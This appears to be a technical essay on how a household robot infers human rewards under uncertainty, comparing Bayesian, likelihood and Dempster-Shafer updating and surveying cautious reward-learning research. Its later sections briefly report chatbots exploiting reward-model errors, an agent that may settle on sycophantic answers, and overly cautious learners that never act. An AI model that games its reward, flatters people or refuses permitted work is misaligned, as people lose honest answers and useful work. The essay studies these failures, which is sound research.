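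The least informative belief function uses this largest constant and puts as much mass as it can on large sets. Every set that contains both hypothesis 2 and hypothesis 3 counts towards the plausibility of hypothesis 3, so these sets can have a total mass of at most 0.125. The nested masses on {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} reach the corresponding limit for every group of hypotheses at once, so they are the unique solution. Cuzzolin notes that Serafín Moral has criticised the axioms behind the approach.

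The same ratio appears outside Dempster-Shafer theory. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework* (2022) derives it from a set of all possible priors. In *Weighted regret-based likelihood* (2013), an agent in complete ignorance gives every probability distribution a weight of 1 and, after an observation, replaces each weight with the distribution's relative likelihood. One way to act on these weights is to multiply them by regret, how far an action falls short of the best one under each hypothesis. After one box, clearing has a greatest weighted regret of 0.125 × 101, or about 12.6, and tidying has 9, so the learner tidies. After a second box, clearing's figure drops to about 1.6 and the learner clears.

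### A second observation

If the person throws out a second box, the likelihoods become 0.64, 0.49 and 0.01, and the plausibilities become 1, 0.766 and 0.016. The masses are 0.234 on {1}, 0.75 on {1, 2} and 0.016 on {1, 2, 3}, so clearing is now worth about 6.8 and the learner clears. The learner would reach the same figure by forming a belief function for each box and combining the two with Dempster's rule.

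The two methods agree here because both observations rank the hypotheses in the same order. They give different results if the person throws out one box and keeps another. Multiplying the likelihoods first gives clearing a value of about -38, while combining the two belief functions by Dempster's rule gives it a value of about -25. Denœux recounts that Shafer later rejected likelihood-based belief functions because of this conflict. A belief function for the whole record should presumably match the combination of belief functions for its independent parts.

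This problem has several solutions. Denœux points to the product rule of possibility theory, which multiplies the plausibilities and rescales them so that the highest is 1. This always gives the same result as multiplying the likelihoods first. *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets* (2020) replaces the nested sets with a single fuzzy set, in which each hypothesis's degree of membership is its relative likelihood. An extended version of Dempster's rule then combines independent observations consistently.

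The same work cites a proof that, without such an extension and under some regularity conditions, only one ordinary mass function depends on relative likelihood alone, agrees with Bayes' rule and combines consistently. It gives each hypothesis its likelihood divided by the sum of all the likelihoods. In the attic example, these are the beliefs of the Bayesian with equal weights, who cleared the attic after the first box. Halpern and Fagin used this argument to question whether belief functions are useful for representing statistical evidence.

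A learner that uses relative likelihood can also lose money. Suppose the person has hidden a prize in one of eleven boxes. They glance at the right box half the time and at each of the other ten 5% of the time. After the person glances at a box, each of the other boxes has a relative likelihood of 0.1, so the learner's belief that the prize is in the box they glanced at is 0.9. The learner would pay up to $90 for a bet that pays $100 if the prize is there. But wherever the prize is, the learner is right only half the time, so at that price it loses $40 on average.

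Denœux accepts that plausibilities defined in this way can incur sure loss, a result he credits to Walley and Moral, but he denies that this matters, because he does not interpret plausibilities as betting prices. That defence does not work for a learner that uses plausibilities to decide whether to clear an attic. *Upper probabilities based only on the likelihood function* (Walley and Moral, 1999) proposes other rules that use only the likelihoods and avoid sure loss.

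### Priors with a floor

Return to full Bayesian updating, but suppose that every prior gives each hypothesis a weight of at least 0.1. The extreme priors now put 0.8 on one hypothesis and 0.1 on each of the others. The worst for clearing puts 0.8 on hypothesis 3. After one box, its weights are proportional to 0.08, 0.07 and 0.08, and clearing is worth

(0.08 × 10 + 0.07 × 8 - 0.08 × 100) / 0.23 = -28.9.

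After two boxes, the weights are proportional to 0.064, 0.049 and 0.008. Clearing is worth 1.9, which is more than tidying is worth, so the learner clears the attic. The last two columns of the table below use the set without a floor.

| Boxes thrown out | Full Bayesian, no floor | Full Bayesian, floor of 0.1 | Dempster-Shafer | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -100 | -78.2 | -100 | -100 |
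| 1 | -100 | -28.9 | -5.25 | 10 |
| 2 | -100 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 3 | -100 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 10 |

The shape of the set of priors affects the learner's behaviour as much as the rule does. With a floor, the full Bayesian learner makes the same choices as the Dempster-Shafer learner from the second box onwards, but without one it never changes its choice. The floor also lowers the value that the maximum-likelihood learner gives to clearing after one box, from 10 to 8.3, because the prior it selects still gives hypothesis 3 some probability. It clears the attic just as early, though.

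Having a floor matters much more than exactly how high it is. With a floor of 0.01 the learner needs four boxes before it clears the attic, with 0.001 it needs five, and with one in a million it needs eight. Each box makes hypothesis 3 about eight times less probable relative to hypothesis 1, so a floor a thousand times lower requires only three or four more observations. These figures hold only if the observations are independent. If the person threw out eight boxes because of one mistaken belief about what was in them, the learner would in effect have seen one choice.

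A designer still has to justify the floor. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, report from preliminary experiments that learning becomes possible once every prior is at least some fixed distance from certainty, however small. They see the main problem as explaining why the set should exclude exactly the priors closer to certainty than that. In the attic example, setting a floor means judging that nobody should begin almost sure that this person treasures the contents. That is reasonable if most people's attics are full of junk, but a learner who knows this did not start out completely ignorant.

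### Values that the learner never sees

Walley's model for learning from counts lets a learner start with no opinion about the next observation and still learn, which seemed to avoid this choice. Piatti and colleagues show that the model fails when the learner cares about something hidden and sees only an imperfect sign of it. Their main example is a medical test that sometimes gives the wrong result. Human behaviour is likewise an imperfect sign of what a person wants, which is hidden.

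Suppose the person wants to get rid of things on some days and to keep them on others, and the learner doesn't know how often they want each. If the learner could see the wishes directly, ten days of wanting to get rid of things would raise the lowest probability of the same wish the next day to 5/6, as ten black balls in a row did for black on the next draw. But if it sees only behaviour, which misrepresents the wish one day in a hundred, the probability that the person will want to get rid of things tomorrow ranges from 0 to 1, however many days the learner has watched.

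The set includes priors arbitrarily close to certainty that the person never wants to get rid of anything. With direct observation, a person who never had that wish could not have produced the record, so updating any of these priors gives that hypothesis probability zero. If behaviour is fallible, such a person would still produce each day's observation by mistake with probability 0.01. For any finite number of such days, some priors in the set are close enough to certainty that the hypothesis remains probable after updating.

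Piatti and colleagues prove that in this model the highest probability of a wish falls below 1 only after behaviour that the wish makes impossible, and the lowest probability rises above 0 only after behaviour that no other wish allows. They add that people who use Walley's model generally treat what they observe as if it were the thing they want to learn about. This has given useful results in practice, but Piatti and colleagues find it hard to justify in theory. A learner watching a human would then be assuming that the person's behaviour never misrepresents what they want.

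### A human who never errs

If the human always chooses optimally, a reward hypothesis gives a choice probability zero unless the choice is optimal under it. Full Bayesian updating drops the priors that are certain of any hypothesis that rules out the observed choice, so it keeps exactly the rewards that make that choice optimal. If the choice is uniquely best under each remaining hypothesis, each has a likelihood of 1. The three rules then agree, because maximum-likelihood updating also keeps all these hypotheses and Dempster-Shafer conditioning puts all its mass on the set of them.

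In the attic, suppose that throwing out a box is uniquely best under hypotheses 1 and 2, and keeping it is uniquely best under hypothesis 3. If a person who always picks the best action throws out one box, hypothesis 3 is ruled out and clearing is worth 8 under every rule. The next table compares this case with that of a person who picks the wrong action one time in a thousand.

| Learner | Value of clearing, no errors | Value of clearing, errors of 1 in 1,000 |
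|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian, no floor | 8 | -100 |
| Full Bayesian, floor of 0.1 | 8.22 | 8.21 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 8 | 7.89 |
| Maximum likelihood | 8 | 8 |
| One prior, equal weights | 9 | 8.95 |

A tiny error rate hardly affects the other learners, but it makes the full Bayesian learner without a floor refuse permanently when it would otherwise have been confident immediately. Piatti and colleagues similarly observe that, with diagnostic tests, a statistician with one prior can safely ignore a very small error rate, while one with a set of nearly certain priors can't.

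The first column doesn't justify assuming that people never err. Under that assumption, if someone who treasures the contents throws out a box by accident, the learner discards the true hypothesis, and a floor can't restore it because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. If the person then keeps the next box, no hypothesis in the example fits both choices, so full Bayesian updating returns an empty set.

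The rules also differ when options tie. A person who doesn't care what happens finds every option optimal, so full Bayesian updating can never rule out complete indifference. If such a person picks evenly between two options, the indifference hypothesis gives each choice a probability of 1/2. Maximum-likelihood updating drops this hypothesis as soon as another one makes the observed choice uniquely best. Under relative likelihood, its plausibility falls more gradually, to 1/2 after one such choice and about 1/1,000 after ten.

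### Hypotheses that predict the same behaviour

Hypothesis 1 can be split into two versions. Under 1a, clearing the attic has a reward of 10, as before. Under 1b, the attic also contains letters that the person has forgotten but would be devastated to lose, so clearing it has a reward of -100. Since the person doesn't remember the letters, both versions predict the same behaviour, including a probability of 0.8 for each box.

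No record of that behaviour can favour version 1a over 1b, or 1b over 1a. Maximum-likelihood updating, which supported clearing the attic after one box, now keeps both versions and values clearing at -100. Under Dempster-Shafer conditioning, both have a plausibility of 1, so every set with any mass contains 1b, and the value is again -100. With a floor of 0.1 on each of the four hypotheses, some prior starts with seven times as much weight on 1b as on 1a, and that ratio never changes. As boxes accumulate, the worst-case value of clearing approaches -86. A Bayesian with equal initial weights ends up with a value near -45, which comes entirely from those weights.

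Walley and Moral designed their rules to leave the learner with completely uninformative conclusions when every reward hypothesis makes the observed behaviour equally probable. If a rule gave an informative conclusion in that case, the information would have to come from something other than the behaviour.

The scale of a reward raises the same difficulty. Dividing every payoff under a hypothesis by ten doesn't change the choices of a person who never errs, so their behaviour can't show whether the payoff for clearing a treasured attic is -100 or -10. But the learner's decision may depend on the scale. Suppose the probabilities of throwing out a box are still 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the payoffs under hypothesis 3 shrink to -10 for clearing and 0.1 for tidying. After one box, the Dempster-Shafer learner values clearing at 6 and tidying at about 0.9, so it clears the attic, whereas with the original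 payoffs it would have waited. If people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, their error rate gives some evidence about the scale. Otherwise the designer has to decide how to compare payoffs across hypotheses.

Watching the person in a different situation can separate hypotheses that further observations of the same behaviour cannot. For example, the learner could bring the letters down from the attic and see what the person does with them.

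## Cautious reward learners and wrong models of the human

Several published reward learners keep more than one reward hypothesis and plan for the worst of them. Matching these learners to rules for updating a set of priors takes some interpretation, because they come from machine learning rather than decision theory. The match shows which hypotheses a learner will discard when its model of the human is wrong.

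### Every reward that explains the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's behaviour to infer a reward function, which assigns a payoff to each action in each state. A state is now a situation the expert might face. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function with payoffs between -1 and 1 that makes the expert's policy (what the expert does in each state) optimal. Full Bayesian updating keeps the same reward functions if, for each reward function in this range, the initial set includes a prior that gives it probability 1, and if the expert is assumed never to err.

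Their learner can query the expert and the environment in any state. Suppose the task has H steps, S states and A actions, and the estimated set should be within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 - δ. In the worst case, the number of queries needed grows as

H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε².

Spreading the queries evenly achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many queries.

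Metelli and colleagues postpone the choice of a reward, so they give no decision rule, and maxmin would not be a useful one. A reward of -1 for every action in every state makes all behaviour equally good, so it is feasible whatever the expert does. Every policy gets the lowest possible total under that reward, so all policies tie in the worst case. An agent could instead judge each policy by how much better it does than the expert's. But the expert's policy is optimal under every feasible reward, so in the environment where the agent watched the expert, it can do no better than copy the expert's policy.

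A learner with only a fixed record of behaviour can't recover the feasible set exactly. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) therefore estimates one set that lies inside it and another that contains it. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes these as the tightest such sets that can be learnt. A cautious agent would need the larger one, since the smaller one may omit the true reward.

### The worst reward near the best fit

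*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies learners that observe comparisons. Developers train chatbots this way: people choose between answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly. Zhu and colleagues assume that a person picks the first of two answers with probability e^x/(e^x + e^y), where x and y are the rewards of the first and second answers, and that each reward is a weighted sum of known features.

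The usual method finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable and acts only on those. This is maximum-likelihood updating if the set includes, for each possible reward, a prior that is certain of it. Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four possible answers, given any number of comparisons above one, the method's answer is on average at least 0.1 worse than the best answer.

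The pessimistic version keeps every reward function within a certain distance of the best fit and values each policy at its lowest expected reward over that region. The region stays wide in directions that the comparisons rarely tested, so the learner gives lower values to answers unlike those people compared. In the same four-answer problem, the learner's shortfall after n comparisons is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n, with probability at least 1 - δ.

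The region that Zhu and colleagues call a confidence set works much like a likelihood threshold. Rewards at its edge make the data less probable than the best fit does, by a factor whose bounds depend on δ and the number of features but not on n. The region therefore narrows as evidence accumulates, as it would with a threshold.

### Caution around one posterior

A learner can also start with one prior, update it by Bayes' rule and add caution afterwards. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) describes a learner that chooses the policy with the highest weighted average of its mean reward over the whole posterior and its mean reward over the worst part, such as the worst 5%. The mean over the worst 5% equals the lowest expected reward over all distributions that raise no hypothesis's posterior probability more than twentyfold. So this learner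 can be seen as a maxmin agent that creates its set of distributions after updating.

In one of their experiments, a machine aged through four states, and the agent could replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing lost little reward on average but occasionally lost a great deal. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions and used the worst 1%. An agent that considered only the mean never replaced parts, while one that considered only the worst 1% always replaced them in the last state and sometimes in the two before it. Agents that weighed both gave up a little average reward for much better protection against the worst cases.

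In another experiment, a demonstrator walked to an exit over white cells, and the agent had to decide whether to take a shortcut over red ones. A maxmin algorithm from earlier work avoided red but also tried to match the demonstration so closely that it did not always reach the exit quickly. The version of Brown and colleagues' method that measures reward relative to the demonstrator did better than the maxmin algorithm on the mean and the worst 5%, again over 2,000 sampled rewards. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous problems.

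*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that observes its rewards directly but is uncertain about its whole environment. The agent adds models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case over that set. If it estimates that a mentor, such as a human, could do much better, it may let the mentor choose. A reward learner could select hypotheses in the same way.

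Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also limit the harm it can do. For any event that has not yet happened and that a program of limited complexity can recognise, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

(1 - β) / (c × w).

Here w is the initial weight of the true model, and c × w is the weight of a rival model that agrees with the true model until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If the rival stays in the set, the agent avoids the event. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, limiting the probability to 1% requires β to be 0.99999.

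### Ensembles of reward models

Recent work on chatbots mostly addresses over-optimisation, in which the true reward rises during training and then falls as the chatbot learns to exploit errors in the reward model. One remedy is to train several reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the lowest score applies the maxmin rule to the ensemble. The paper itself draws on robust decision-making to derive a pessimistic score from the worst case over distributions close to the learner's own.

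*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest score within a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism when a system generates several answers and returns the highest-scoring one.

If each model in an ensemble fits the data about as well as it can, the ensemble resembles the set of rewards that pass a strict likelihood threshold, but contains only a few of them. Those few may also share an error. If five models each had a 10% chance of overrating a bad answer, all five would do so once in 100,000 cases if their errors were independent, but once in ten if they had the same flaw. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles are more robust when their members differ from pretraining onwards than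 when they share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied models may share the errors that optimisation exploits, and *PIRA* (2025) likewise describes ensembles as only partly robust.

### Mislabelled boxes

The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues and of Cohen and Hutter assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. Suppose this assumption fails in the earlier example of the household robot, which must choose between clearing an attic and tidying it. The person treasures the contents, so clearing has a reward of -100 and tidying a reward of 1. But someone has mislabelled the boxes "old newspapers", so the person throws out nine in ten. The learner has the same three hypotheses as before, and none of them accounts for the labels, so it still predicts that someone who treasures the contents will throw out only one box in ten.

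The table shows when each learner first clears the attic if the person has thrown out every box so far. The learners with a single prior start with equal weights on the three hypotheses. The likelihood thresholds apply to the set that contains, for each hypothesis, a prior that is certain of it, and all averages of those priors.

| Learner | Boxes before it clears | Value it then gives clearing |
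|---|---|---|
| One prior, mean reward | 1 | 2.3 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 10 |
| Most probable hypotheses, β = 0.95 | 2 | 8 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 2 | 6.8 |
| Full Bayesian, floor of 0.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| One prior, worst 5% | 3 | 5.5 |
| Likelihood threshold of 0.1 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Likelihood threshold of 0.01 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Full Bayesian, no floor | Never | |

After two boxes, a threshold of 0.1 excludes the prior that assigns probability 1 to the person treasuring the contents, but it keeps averages of priors that give this hypothesis enough weight to deter the learner until the third box.

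Every learner that clears the attic gets -100, though all but the first had estimated a worst case above 1. A threshold ten times lower delays the mistake by only one box, because each box favours the hypothesis that the human wants the attic empty by 8 to 1. The full Bayesian learner without a floor avoids the loss, but only because it wouldn't clear the attic even for someone who wanted it empty.

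Cohen and Hutter's proof of the guarantee uses an inequality that holds when the true hypothesis is on the list. The probability that this hypothesis's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is then at most 1/k. Two discarded boxes reduce the weight of the hypothesis that the person treasures the contents from 1/3 to about 0.009, which is 1/38 of its starting value. If the person does treasure the contents and the model of the person is correct, a drop this large happens at most 2.6% of the time. With the wrong labels, the first two boxes alone cause it 81% of the time, and with enough boxes it is practically certain. The inequality does not apply in that case because no hypothesis on the list describes a person who treasures the contents and throws out nine boxes in ten.

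An isolated mistake does less damage. Suppose the person throws out one box by accident and keeps the next two. This record has a probability of 0.081 if they treasure the contents, 0.063 if they want most things gone and 0.032 if they want the attic empty. A maximum-likelihood learner that selects again from the whole set would correctly conclude that they treasure the contents, unless it had already cleared the attic after the first box. More observations correct for occasional accidents, but they reinforce the learner's error when the person's mistakes are systematic. In the long run, anyone who treasures the contents but throws out more than about 36% of the boxes will look more like someone who wants most things gone.

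### How much error the standard models allow

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask when a learner with a wrong model of the human still infers a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They assume unlimited data. If the learner assumes that people always choose optimally, any error in that model can lead it to infer a reward with different optimal policies.

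The most common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. This model is much more robust to errors about the person. Skalse and Abate prove that it leads to the right optimal policies as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often. Many careless people meet this condition, but the person with mislabelled boxes doesn't, because their most common action is the wrong one. If the learner also needs to rank all the non-optimal policies, the model can be wrong only about β.

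Neither model is robust to a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future. Suppose someone chooses a payoff of 1 now over a payoff of R five steps later. If each step of delay reduces a payoff's value to them by 20%, their choice shows only that R is below 3.05. A learner that assumes a reduction of 1% concludes that R is below 1.05. If R is 3 and the learner assumes that people never err, it rules out the true value under full Bayesian, maximum-likelihood and Dempster-Shafer updating.

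In these theorems, any difference in the optimal policies is a failure, so they don't show how bad the errors are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead use a distance between rewards that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a mistake about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic. In the attic, the learner might assume that the person could have moved a box to the garage when the garage was locked.

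The feasible reward set is also sensitive to occasional mistakes by the expert, because it depends on whether the expert ever takes an action, not on how often. Metelli and colleagues bound the distance between two feasible sets using the differences between the two problems. If an expert takes one wrong action at the first of ten steps, the bound is 1.82, and the greatest possible distance is 2. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses how to define such sets for imperfect experts.

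People may also still be learning what to do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose average loss from poor choices shrinks over time, and finds that this assumption is not generally enough to infer their full preferences. Assuming Boltzmann rationality gives bounds on the error that depend on how often the person visits each state, but it requires the person to know the exact value of every action, which a learner does not.

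A wrong model can also affect what an agent observes. In *Epistemic Traps* (2026), an agent chooses between honest and sycophantic answers. With a correct model, it settles on honesty whenever people reward honesty more often than sycophancy. With a wrong model, it is certain to settle on honesty only if people reward honesty more than half the time and sycophancy less than half the time. If they reward honesty 90% of the time and sycophancy 60%, the agent may settle on sycophancy and stay there.

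### Including models of the human in the set

A natural response is to make the learner uncertain about the human as well as the reward. The simplest way is to vary β. Brown and colleagues used a β of 10, which allowed for occasional mistakes, and their most cautious policy differed from the demonstration in one cell. With a much larger β, the policy copied every demonstrated action. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β for comparisons where people are expected to be biased, which gives those comparisons less weight.

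In the attic example, halving β would weaken the evidence each box gives for wanting the attic empty from 8:1 to about 2.7:1. That would delay the mistake but not prevent it, because at any β above zero, throwing out a box still counts as evidence against treasuring the contents. To avoid the mistake, the learner needs a hypothesis under which the person is wrong in a particular direction.

So we add a fourth hypothesis, that the person treasures the contents but believes the labels, and throws out a box with probability 0.8. Like the earlier hypothesis about forgotten letters, it predicts the same behaviour as wanting the attic empty. An agent that uses maximum-likelihood updating, any likelihood threshold or Dempster-Shafer conditioning therefore keeps the true hypothesis, values clearing at -100 and tidies forever. With equal starting weights, Brown and colleagues' worst 5% and Cohen and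 Hutter's β of 0.95 also give -100.

This protects the person with mislabelled boxes but gives a worse result to everyone who really wants an empty attic. If one household in a hundred had wrong labels and the rest wanted the attic empty, always clearing would earn 8.9 on average and always tidying would earn 1. If one in five had wrong labels, clearing would lose 12 on average. Clearing does better than tidying only if the proportion of households with wrong labels is below about 8.2%. A maxmin learner that knew the proportion was at most 5% would value clearing at 4.5 and clear the attic. But it can't learn that proportion by watching one person throw out more boxes.

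Adding more models of the human makes the problem worse. A person who wants an empty attic and always chooses well behaves exactly like one who wants a full attic and always chooses badly. If the set allows every such pairing of reward and human model, behaviour gives no information about values. Preferring the simplest pairing isn't enough to learn both the reward and the human model from one set of data, according to a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that Skalse and Abate cite.

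Too much caution also causes problems outside the attic. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. To limit caution, Brown and colleagues weigh the average outcome as well as the worst ones, while Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores the least probable models. Both methods rely on the posterior, so they are safe only if the learner has good reason to consider the dangerous hypotheses improbable.

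Better evidence can help more than a different rule, but to get it the learner must first suspect that the labels are wrong. If the learner corrects them, someone who treasures the contents should start keeping nine boxes in ten, while someone who wants an empty attic will carry on as before. After a long record with the wrong labels, a full Bayesian learner with a floor of 0.1 on each of the four hypotheses would need to see only three more boxes thrown out before clearing the attic.

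An agent could also ask the person, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does when it defers to its mentor. But their limit on the probability that the agent causes a new event doesn't cover what the mentor does. If the mentor is the person who believes the labels, the agent can defer, the mentor can clear the attic, and the theorem still holds.
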